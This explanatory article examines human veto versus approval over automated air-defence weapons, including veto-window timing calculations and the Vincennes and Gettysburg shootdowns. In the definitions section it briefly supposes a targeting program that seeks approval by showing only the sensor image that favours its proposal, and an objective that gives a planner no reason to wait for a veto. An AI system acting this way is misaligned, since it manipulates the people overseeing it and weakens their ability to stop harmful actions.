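# Designing veto authority in human-on-the-loop targeting under time pressure

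## What is a veto over a weapon, and how does it differ from approval?

A veto over a weapon is a human action that stops an attack that would otherwise go ahead, while approval is a human action without which the attack does not happen. With plenty of time and a clear picture, the two might give a person much the same control over the shot. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator is busy with another target or the radio link has failed, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one subject only to a veto does.

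Vetoes of this kind are most familiar from air defence, which involves finding, tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated features and reported that at least 89 armed forces use such systems. Two well-known American examples are Aegis, the radar and missile system on many warships, and Patriot, a land-based missile battery. Bode and Watts trace the weakening of human control in air defence to speed, because supersonic aircraft and better missiles made the job more complicated and left people less time to do it. The same question about stopping a shot now arises with loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves on the target they attack.

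### From detection to firing

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, from the order to fire to the result. Armed forces divide up the steps before that order in different ways, but a simple version of the whole sequence is detect, track, identify, decide, engage and assess.

A radar or other sensor first detects an object. The system then tracks it by linking successive detections into a path with a speed, height and heading. Identification labels the track as, for example, friendly, unknown or hostile. One of the main tools for this is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question and coded answer by which aircraft show that they are friendly. A missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a broken set is also silent. The next step is deciding whether to shoot and with what. The weapon then launches and flies to its target,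 and a person or program assesses whether it hit and whether a second shot is necessary.

People can intervene at each of these points. Before anything appears on the radar, a commander chooses the area to defend, the system's mode and the rules by which it labels tracks. During identification, an operator can question the aircraft again or correct a wrong label, which may make a veto unnecessary. Approval and veto, in the strict sense, occur at the decision stage. Once the weapon is in the air, a person can stop it only if it can still receive and carry out an abort command. After the assessment, a person can refuse the next shot.

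*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student case study presented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives rough timings for Patriot. It allows 20 seconds for radar and other sensors to detect a launch. The officer in charge then has 10 to 60 seconds to verify it, look at the predicted point of impact and identify the object, with an assistant's help. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20 seconds. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, and all of the variation comes from the officer's step. The figures are based on open sources and are not Army measurements, but they show that the officer's step would shrink first if the crew had to hurry.

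### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually classify autonomous weapons by the person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches three common phrases to the US Defense Department's categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the system can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A veto belongs to this arrangement. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once switched on, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

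Not everyone draws the lines in the same places. Bode and Watts, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, distinguish five levels of control:

- a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack;
- a person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests;
- a program selects the target and needs a person's approval;
- a program selects the target and gives a person a limited time to veto;
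- a program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

They class both approval and the veto as "on the loop" because in both cases the person is reacting to the machine's choice. That is fair as a description of who chooses, but it hides the fact that if the person does nothing, a system that needs approval holds fire while one subject to a veto can shoot. The narrower usage, in which a human is on the loop only if the system can fire without a human act, is therefore better for thinking about vetoes.

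Bode and Watts also group the two because, they argue, a requirement for approval can turn into a time-limited veto in practice when an air defence system runs at machine speed. This can be true of how the crew behaves. If the crew has no time to examine each proposal and approves all of them except the odd one that looks wrong, then approval has become a habit and only the refusals involve any thought. The crew is then behaving as it would with a veto. The claim can't be literally true, though, because under an approval rule the system still doesn't fire if the crew says nothing.

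A single weapon can also move between these arrangements when its crew changes mode. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, as Bertuccelli describes it, the system queries the crew and the crew responds. In automatic mode, the system engages without crew input. Even with the same equipment and crew, silence holds fire in the first mode but permits it in the second. Whether Patriot has a human in the loop or on it therefore depends on the mode. In remarks published by the National Academies, the human-factors researcher Mary Cummings made the broader point that one mission will normally use several levels of automation, which differ by task and even by phase of flight.

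Bertuccelli labels the two Patriot modes with terms that are also common in aviation. Management by consent means that the automation cannot act until a person agrees, which is approval. Management by exception means that the automation can start an action on its own and the person steps in only when something looks wrong, which is the veto. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. The preference moved towards exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was not very critical. A weapon crew under attack faces high time pressure and workload, but its task is highly critical, so the survey doesn't settle which scheme such a crew would want. The survey also recorded opinions, so it offers little evidence of how well pilots perform under either scheme. It is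 still relevant to vetoes because 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some time, and people cannot veto an action they did not see coming.

### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

A ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is the usual way to place consent and exception among the other possibilities. The two MIT researchers were writing about the remote control of underwater vehicles, not weapons. These vehicles used sensors and mechanical arms for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects, in which an arm can often wait while its operator thinks.

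The wording that most people now cite comes from a paper of 2000 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces it in order to criticise it. In paraphrase the levels are these:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
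| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most here because level 6 is the first at which the machine can fire without a person's approval. The boundary between levels 6 and 7 is less clear, because level 6 gives the operator "restricted" time to veto without specifying how much. If the time is half a second, the operator learns of the shot more or less as it happens, which is very nearly level 7. A designer could truthfully describe a weapon as level 6 even if its operator could do nothing except read about the result.

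Canellas and Haga (2020) report Sheridan's later explanation that the levels in his scale were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* mainly criticises the scale for using a single line from human to machine. It proposes separate dimensions for automation and human control, and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. An air defence display that automatically sorts the objects in a crowded sky, leaving the crew more time to judge, could be an example. It is much less clear whether both are possible when the whole engagement lasts a few seconds.

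Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a different solution, which was to split the machine's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. This matters for approval as much as for the veto, because a crew that switches from automatic to semi-automatic takes back the choice of action but not the analysis. The machine may still have assigned the label on the track that the crew must now judge.

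### Time, silence and the machine's goal

A veto works only if its latency is no longer than its window. The *veto window* is the time from when an operator can first see the system's planned action to the last moment when it can still be stopped. *Veto latency* is the time the operator needs to notice the planned action, judge it and get a stop command to the weapon. In an invented example, a battery shows its chosen target 12 seconds before launch and nobody can recall the missile afterwards, so the window is 12 seconds. An operator who needs three seconds to notice, seven to judge and one to get the command through has a latency of 11 seconds and succeeds with a second to spare. If the operator had to check another screen and that took more than a second, the veto would fail, even though the weapon's specification still included one.

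The *default on silence* is what the system does if the operator has not answered when the window closes. In the example just given, the battery launches at the twelfth second. Silence is an awkward signal to rely on because the system receives the same input whether the operator agrees, is undecided or has not looked at the screen.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine missed. For example, an operator might see the label "hostile" and never look at the track's height and speed. The *objective* is the quantity that a planner or learning system is built to maximise. Researchers call it reward when a learning system receives it. If a planner's score counts only the incoming missiles destroyed, waiting for an operator who might say no does not raise that score.

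An objective can also distort the approval itself. *Approval-seeking* is behaviour that makes a human more likely to approve without making the approval more likely to be right. For example, a targeting program might display the one sensor image that supports its proposal and leave out the two that don't. Besides attacks on civilians, a veto most often exists to prevent *fratricide*, or friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

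### A veto that exists only on paper

The central difficulty is that a veto can exist in the design documents and still be unusable because the person who holds it lacks time, information, attention or authority. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) illustrates the problem with an imaginary "Weapon B". A person helps frame the selection of targets at the start, the weapon then chooses the specific target, and the person has very little time to override it. The paper treats whether a human controls Weapon B as more than a technical question, and asks for guidelines on when a person can in fact override the weapon.

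The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has not treated air defence systems as a problem. According to Bode and Watts, this is because the systems work within tight limits, they target munitions instead of people, and humans can still override them. Bode and Watts dispute the last reason. In their account, the speed of the systems and the complexity of the task often leave operators unable to deliberate at all, and an override is then a weak ground for exempting the systems.

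More time would not solve every case, because the operator also needs a basis for judgment. Bode and Watts set three conditions beyond the ability to abort: the operator must understand how the system makes its targeting decisions and where it is weak, understand the situation outside, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. The third is probably the hardest to meet. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) points to people who must decide entirely from automated inputs they cannot evaluate independently, and an operator in that position can use the veto but has no independent grounds for doing so.

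Attention fails because of the work that automation leaves to the operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, because the machine takes the routine work and the operator remains responsible for whatever is abnormal. Bertuccelli sees the same pattern in Patriot crews, comparing them to air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, who watch for long periods for an event that demands a quick and precise response. A veto depends on this kind of watching more than approval does, since under approval the machine must stop until the operator responds.

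Authority is the easiest of the four to overlook. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an organisation gives someone responsibility for an outcome without enough power to affect it. Rank can produce a mild form of this. In the Patriot crew that Bertuccelli describes, one officer identifies the target and decides on the engagement, and an assistant fires the missile. An assistant who spots a mistake may therefore have to persuade the officer first, which uses up part of the window.

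Douer and Meyer also tried to measure how much a person contributes. Their model uses information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Roughly, if an observer can already predict from the machine's output whether the weapon will fire, the person has added little. They found that the human share of responsibility is often low even when the human has major functions to perform. The model does not account for time, as they acknowledge, so it cannot show how a window of a few seconds affects that share, though haste seems unlikely to raise it. Douer and Meyer warn that operators can bear full legal responsibility for a harmful outcome even when they had too little control to prevent it.

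## How much time does an operator have to say no?

An operator on a warship might have most of a minute to stop a shot at a slow missile flying just above the sea. If the missile were three times as fast, the operator might have about seven seconds. Both figures come from the same sum. Take the time the missile needs to reach the nearest point at which shooting it down is still useful, then subtract the time for tracking it and the time for the interceptor (the defending missile) to fly to that point:

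W = (D − R) / v − T − R / u

Here W is the veto window, D is the distance at which the radar first detects the missile, and R is the shortest distance from the ship at which an intercept is still useful. The attacking missile flies at speed v, tracking takes time T, and the interceptor averages speed u. A veto works only if its latency, the time from noticing the planned shot to stopping it, is no more than W.

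The formula gives the longest possible window because it assumes that the system shows its planned shot as soon as tracking ends and then holds fire until the last useful moment. Launching earlier shortens the window unless the crew can abort the interceptor in flight.

### A worked example

This example uses round, illustrative numbers. The curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is fairly close. A common approximation for radar detection range in kilometres is 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For a ship's radar 16 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, that gives about 25.7 km. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 5 km away, tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second.

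| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 25.7 km to 5 km | 69.0 s | 23.0 s |
| Less tracking | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Less interceptor flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Veto window | 53.4 s | 7.4 s |

The operator in the previous section's example, with a latency of 11 seconds, could veto the shot at the slower missile with more than 40 seconds to spare, but would be almost four seconds too late for the faster one. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window to about a seventh, rather than a third, because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take just as long. If tracking took five seconds longer, the operator would have only about two seconds to veto the shot at the faster missile.

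### Several missiles at once

The calculation so far assumes one missile and one operator with nothing else to do. Suppose instead that four missiles arrive together at 400 metres per second, which gives a window of about 36 seconds, and that the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each. Judging all four takes 40 seconds, so the window closes during the fourth judgment, even if noticing the tracks and sending the commands take no time.

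In a textbook chapter on missile defence, Boord and Hoffman consider missiles arriving simultaneously from different directions the worst case for a defender's timeline. The radar will not detect all the missiles at the same moment, and a launcher can usually fire only one interceptor at a time. It must therefore fire some interceptors before the last useful moment, which further shortens the operator's time to veto those shots.

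An operator could save time by judging the whole raid once, as one group, but a friendly aircraft flying near the missiles could then get the same label. Dividing the tracks among several people avoids this, as long as each has the authority to stop a shot.

Large raids do happen. On 9 January 2024, defenders in the Red Sea shot down 18 drones and three missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle*, but several ships and a carrier's jets shared the work. Daily totals can also exaggerate the load at any one moment. The destroyer USS Laboon and carrier jets shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours on 26 December 2023, according to Nieberg (2024) in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. That is an average of one every 35 minutes, though it doesn't show how many tracks an operator had to judge at once.

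### Weapons too fast for a veto on each shot

Close-in guns are a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the range of the best-known one, Phalanx, at a couple of miles, and the speed of the missiles that worry navies most at half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds, and aiming and the flight of the shells take up some of that time.

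The gun therefore runs the whole engagement automatically. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists search, threat evaluation, firing, kill assessment and ceasing fire among its automatic functions. Kunstmann (2025), writing for the US Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, explains that such weapons are meant to respond faster than people can. A person might still cut a burst short, but Phalanx would fire 75 rounds for each second they took to react, based on the rate of 4,500 a minute that Ziezulewicz (2024) gives in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*. Ziezulewicz also reports that the destroyer Gravely used the gun on a missile less than a nautical mile away. At 300 metres per second, that missile would have been about six seconds from the ship.

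Crews of armoured vehicles with active protection systems have even less time. These systems detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and destroy or deflect it close to the vehicle. In another illustrative case, a rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second, which is too short for anyone to read a warning, let alone judge it.

With both kinds of weapon, the commander decides whether to switch on the automatic mode rather than whether to fire at a particular target. This means judging whether anything that meets the system's criteria, for the next hour or the next stretch of water, is likely enough to be a threat. Switching the mode off is still a kind of veto, but it blocks every shot at once and usually has to come before the target appears.

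This decision can also come too late. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark. According to a timeline on Station HYPO, a naval history website, the jet fired the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles away, two minutes before impact. With about one minute left, the officer in charge of the ship's weapons gave permission to put the Phalanx gun on standby. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to that officer, and the missile hit. The attack killed 37 sailors. Two minutes would have been plenty of time for an alert crew with the gun already in automatic mode.

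Leaving the mode on is also risky. National Security Journal reports that a Phalanx once locked onto the wrong target and fired on a friendly American jet.

Montgomery (2019) argues in *Trust in the Machine* that policy-makers who insist on human judgment assume crews will have time that they may not have. The paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer whose Aegis system needs an operator's permission to fire. The crew has less than five seconds when the alarm sounds, and the ship is lost. Montgomery chose the timing, so the story is not evidence of how often this would happen, but it does show why a commander might prefer a veto to approval. However, an operator could hardly have used a veto in that time either, so switching to a veto would have saved the ship by removing human judgment from the decision to fire.

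### What Red Sea crews reported

Since late 2023 the Houthis, an armed group that controls part of Yemen, have fired drones and missiles at merchant ships and warships in and around the Red Sea. The captain of USS Mason described seeing ballistic missiles one to two minutes away but having 9 to 15 seconds to choose an action, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, a transcript of a 60 Minutes television report. Nieberg writes that the captain of USS Carney told reporters the whole process took 9 to 20 seconds. In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was on deck.

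BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* reports that the British destroyer's crew had longer, two minutes from a detected launch, to decide whether the missile threatened their ship or nearby merchant vessels. The accounts are probably compatible because they measure different intervals. Such a missile takes roughly two minutes to arrive, while the Mason's captain had 9 to 15 seconds left to decide. Ballistic missiles come from high up, so the horizon matters less than in the worked example, but tracking and the interceptor's flight still take time.

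These are officers' estimates to journalists, and nobody has published a log to compare them with. They also describe approving a shot more than vetoing one. Diamond's captain told Forces News that officers choose the target and send the missile. Still, deciding whether to stop a shot should take about as long as deciding whether to order one. Within the reported range, an operator who needs 11 seconds to veto would succeed in a 15-second window and fail in a nine-second one.

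Latency may be longer at sea than in a drill for two reasons. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the Laboon's sailors sometimes had seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire, and conferring takes up part of that time. Crews also spend long periods on watch before they have to act. The Royal Navy (2025) describes Diamond's actions as lasting seconds after many hours on watch, and the BBC found most of the crew working shifts of 8 to 12 hours. An operator who has watched an empty screen for hours will probably be slower to notice a planned shot than one who expects a test.

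Crews still face such raids. In *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*, Hlad (2026) reports that another American destroyer fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones on a ten-month deployment. But more time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck (2025) says the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet partly because of rushed training and failed equipment.

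### What buys time, and what it costs

**Earlier warning** adds directly to the window. In the worked example, raising the radar from 16 to 64 metres would let it detect the 900-metre-per-second missile at about 42 km, lengthening the window from 7 seconds to 26. Ships can't carry radars much higher, as Boord and Hoffman point out, but an aircraft could carry one at 1,000 metres, which would extend the same window to more than two minutes.

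The main cost is money. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) concluded that US Navy ships needed an elevated sensor and a way to engage targets beyond the horizon, but warned that new classes of sensor would require a significant increase in the Navy's budget.

Intelligence can provide warning with fewer resources. An American admiral says in Rev's transcript that attacks often came five or ten minutes after a Houthi scout drone appeared. Defense One (2025) reports that the crew of USS Stockdale used analysis from headquarters to adjust their radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before an attack. But a crew that expects an attack may be more likely to see one in an ambiguous track.

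**Rules set in advance** let operators make some judgements before they are under time pressure. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes an American ship defence system whose operators enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic firing beforehand. In its fictional example, officers enter these rules early in the evening. Later, an aircraft leaves the civilian traffic pattern and launches missiles, and the system changes the aircraft's label from "assumed friendly" to hostile. The officers fight the first part of the battle in semi-automatic mode and the last part in automatic.

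A drawback of writing rules in advance is that they may not fit the traffic hours later. One remedy is to make permission expire. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated a defence against drones in which a human authorisation lasts 15 seconds and a threat confirmation lasts 10. The system sends its vehicles only while both are valid, so an old permission cannot authorise a response to a new situation. But the crew must keep renewing permission, which takes up attention. Permission that arrives after the threat confirmation has expired also has no effect until the sensors confirm the threat again.

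**Later commitment** means holding fire for as long as the shot remains useful. The 53-second window depends on this delay, which gives up the chance of a second shot. If the crew wanted five seconds to see whether the first interceptor had hit, and enough time to fire another if it had missed, the window would shrink to about 39 seconds. Against the faster missile, there isn't enough time for this sequence even with no human involved.

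Each second of waiting also lets the missile get closer to the ship before it is intercepted. In one of Boord and Hoffman's examples, the radar detects a missile 56 km away, travelling at three times the speed of sound. The defence launches an interceptor 10 seconds later, which travels at the speed of sound and meets the missile 11.3 km from the ship. Giving an operator another 10 seconds would reduce that distance to about 8.7 km.

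A faster interceptor can be committed later with less of this loss. In the worked example, even a weapon that hit instantly would add only the 5.6 seconds of interceptor flight. Lasers are nearly that fast, but Boord and Hoffman note that the beam weakens sharply with distance and that fog and rain are likely to limit lasers to very short ranges.

Actions that can be undone let a crew respond before it is sure. On the night of the BBC's visit, Diamond's crew raised the air threat warning to red when they detected a launch, then lowered it to yellow and white as they tracked the missile and found that it was no danger to them. The false alarm caused some lost sleep and anxiety. Decoys are another option. Launching one at a track that turns out to be friendly does far less harm than firing an interceptor, but a ship can run out of decoys, and they don't fool every missile.

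An interceptor that the crew can abort in flight would add the most time for a veto. In the worked example, the ship could fire at the slower missile as soon as tracking ended and meet it about 17 km out. The operator could spend nearly all of the interceptor's 19-second flight judging the target without giving up the early shot. The final dive of a loitering munition could also allow time for a veto if the munition still accepted commands. However, the abort command must arrive in time, and each cancelled shot can waste a missile that costs as much as $4 million, according to Rev's transcript.

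## How does Aegis let a crew stop a shot, and what happened when it mattered?

The crew of an Aegis ship can stop a shot hours ahead, by writing the rules on which tracks the system may attack, or in the last seconds, by not turning a key. The two best-known mistaken shots that nobody stopped came from American cruisers. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet in December 2024. On the public evidence, Aegis did not fire by itself in either case. Each captain decided to fire because the crew had mistaken the aircraft for an enemy, and the people who might have recognized the mistake did not stop the shot in time.

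### Rules, modes and a key

Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the controls in *Army of None* (2018). A crew sets Aegis up with *doctrine statements*, if-then rules for how the system should treat a track. To give an invented example, a rule might have Aegis engage any track that is within 30 km, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, and that gives no friendly IFF reply. The crew can switch rules on and off as the ship moves from open ocean to waters under busy airline routes.

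The crew also chooses how much Aegis may do without them. In manual mode, people take each step themselves. Semi-automatic mode automates some of the steps and a third mode automates more, but both require a person's approval to fire. Only Auto-Special relies on a veto, with Aegis firing at whatever meets the rules unless somebody intervenes. Scharre also describes a physical key, the fire inhibit switch, which blocks every launch while it is in its safe position, so in Auto-Special the crew can use it to veto every shot at once.

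American air defence crews have separate orders for stopping a single engagement. *Cease engagement* halts the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight carry on. *Hold fire*, the emergency order, also covers destroying missiles in flight.

A crew can also apply a hold before any target appears. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military's inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), recorded that one of the cruiser's two Phalanx guns was out of order that morning and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. In automatic mode the gun fires unless the crew intervenes, but the hold kept it from firing if they did nothing.

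Firing the missiles on the Vincennes required several human actions. The captain decided to engage, and the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator gave the order to take the track. The missile system supervisor asked for that order again, heard it confirmed and pressed a button marked "firing authorize". The captain also had to turn a firing key. If any of them had done nothing, the missiles would presumably have stayed on the launcher. Fogarty's published report omits the doctrine statements active on the ship that day, but in this sequence the crew clearly had to approve the shot.

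Navy commanders often practise *command by negation*, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless a senior officer overrules them, so the veto is over people rather than a machine. A ship's missiles can therefore need the crew's approval to fire, while the admiral in charge of the whole group has only a veto, and the shot goes ahead unless the admiral objects.

### The Vincennes and the reported descent

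On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran and Iraq were at war, and the United States was escorting tankers through the Gulf. After the attack on the Stark the year before, the United States had revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and the military.

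Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. The table gives Greenwich times, distances from the Vincennes in nautical miles and altitudes from the ship's own data.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 ft | The crew sends its first radio warning |
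| 6:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code; another operator tags the track as an F-14; a gun jams |
| 6:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the track may be an airliner |
| 6:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 ft | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 6:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | Reports of a descent soon begin; the captain decides to engage |
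| 6:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | Two missiles launch; they hit the airliner 8 miles away at 13,500 ft |

The operators could not identify the aircraft by radar because they could not tell a contact's size. The F-14 label came from IFF. Airliners reply in a mode that all aircraft can use, and Flight 655 did so throughout. But the identification supervisor saw a reply in a military mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. His equipment picked up replies from an area that he had to move by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The main Aegis computers never attached that code to the airliner.

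The altitude error is stranger, because the ship's data show that the airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. According to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the inquiry, the petty officer was reportedly yelling by the end. Crew members later recalled altitudes between 6,000 and 10,000 feet when the ship fired, thousands of feet too low.

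One of the recalled figures, 7,800 feet, was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the hit, as it fell. That explains some of the memories but not the warnings given before the launch. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that a man who was sure he was watching an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit one. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or listeners might have mistaken his ranges for altitudes. Range falls steadily as an aircraft approaches, so either mistake would sound like a descent.

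Fogarty's timeline also raises the possibility that the identification supervisor read a different aircraft's speed. The Vincennes first shared the airliner's track with other ships as number 4474, and the number later changed to 4131. At 6:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The supervisor later recalled the airliner doing 445 knots, although its recorded speed was never much above 385. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having shared the airliner's number, but a person could still have looked up the old one. The similar speeds may also be a coincidence, since the timeline doesn't show the supervisor looking up the old number.

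The ship repeated the false figures in its written report to its superiors, giving the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, and its speed as 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour). In his first public account, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The airliner was climbing inside its corridor.

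### Who could have stopped the Vincennes?

Rogers had the clearest chance to stop the shot, and he partly used it by waiting. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come to about 10, which gave him just over a minute and a half more. Waiting should help because more evidence can arrive, but Rogers was also fighting the gunboats, and the new evidence he received about the aircraft's height was false. By Crist's account, he had less than a minute for the final decision.

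His main adviser on air threats, who sat beside him, had a small display that showed the airliner's true altitude. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the display. He told the inquiry that he had worked with the people making the reports and had no reason to doubt them.

At 6:51 another officer saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and correctly warned of a "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the preparations continued. The warning was not an order to stop, and nobody had to answer it before firing.

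The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had the authority to refuse the engagement, but he agreed to it on condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first. He was aboard another ship without a usable live data link, so his approval relied on what the Vincennes told him, which he could not check.

Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, took the aircraft for a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because it would pass far from his ship, and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. The Sides had just come under Rogers's tactical command, and nothing in the public timeline shows that its captain's view reached Rogers.

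The approval mechanism worked on the Vincennes, since Aegis would not have launched without the crew, but Rogers approved the shot on the basis of false reports. Replacing approval with a veto would not have helped, because he would have judged the same reports. The missiles hit the airliner about 19 seconds after launch. Even if the ship could have destroyed them in flight, somebody would have had to discover the mistake in that time.

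### The Gettysburg and almost five minutes of silence

A veto had a real chance of stopping the Gettysburg's shot at its second target. The cruiser was running air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, and had rejoined the group only three or four days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group, and that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two.

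The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions, so this account comes largely from journalists who quoted it. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the Truman launched strikes on the Houthis. The Gettysburg had not helped plan them, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

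As the jets came back to land, the Gettysburg's watch was changing over. The ship's helicopter was also landing, so the ship had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble and that the sailors on watch did not know their IFF was failing. They believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. When two F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared on their screens as "unknown", the sailors took them for anti-ship missiles.

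The Gettysburg fired a missile at each jet between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second pilot lit the afterburners to outrun the other missile and saw its motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, and the published accounts don't explain why.

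Word of the mistake had begun to spread at 11:25. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, apparently on the strike group's staff rather than in the cruiser's crew, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports.

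An order could have made a difference during only part of those five minutes. They began with the first report of the engagement, when the first missile was in the air or about to be. An order could have saved that jet only if the Gettysburg had received it at once and could still have aborted the missile. Both launches fell between 11:25 and 11:26, so the second came at most about a minute after the first. That probably left some tens of seconds to prevent it, no less than the time in which Red Sea crews said they decided to fire. By the end of the five minutes, both missiles had already hit or missed, and an order could have protected only the third jet and any others still in the air.

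Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that, according to investigators, sailors on watch across the strike group had both the information and the time to prevent the incident. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that subordinates have some freedom to act but that superiors must override an order that could be wrong or dangerous. This is command by negation with a duty to intervene, which nobody fulfilled in time.

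Some people tried to stop the firing, but TWZ reports that others ignored or did not hear their calls to cease fire.

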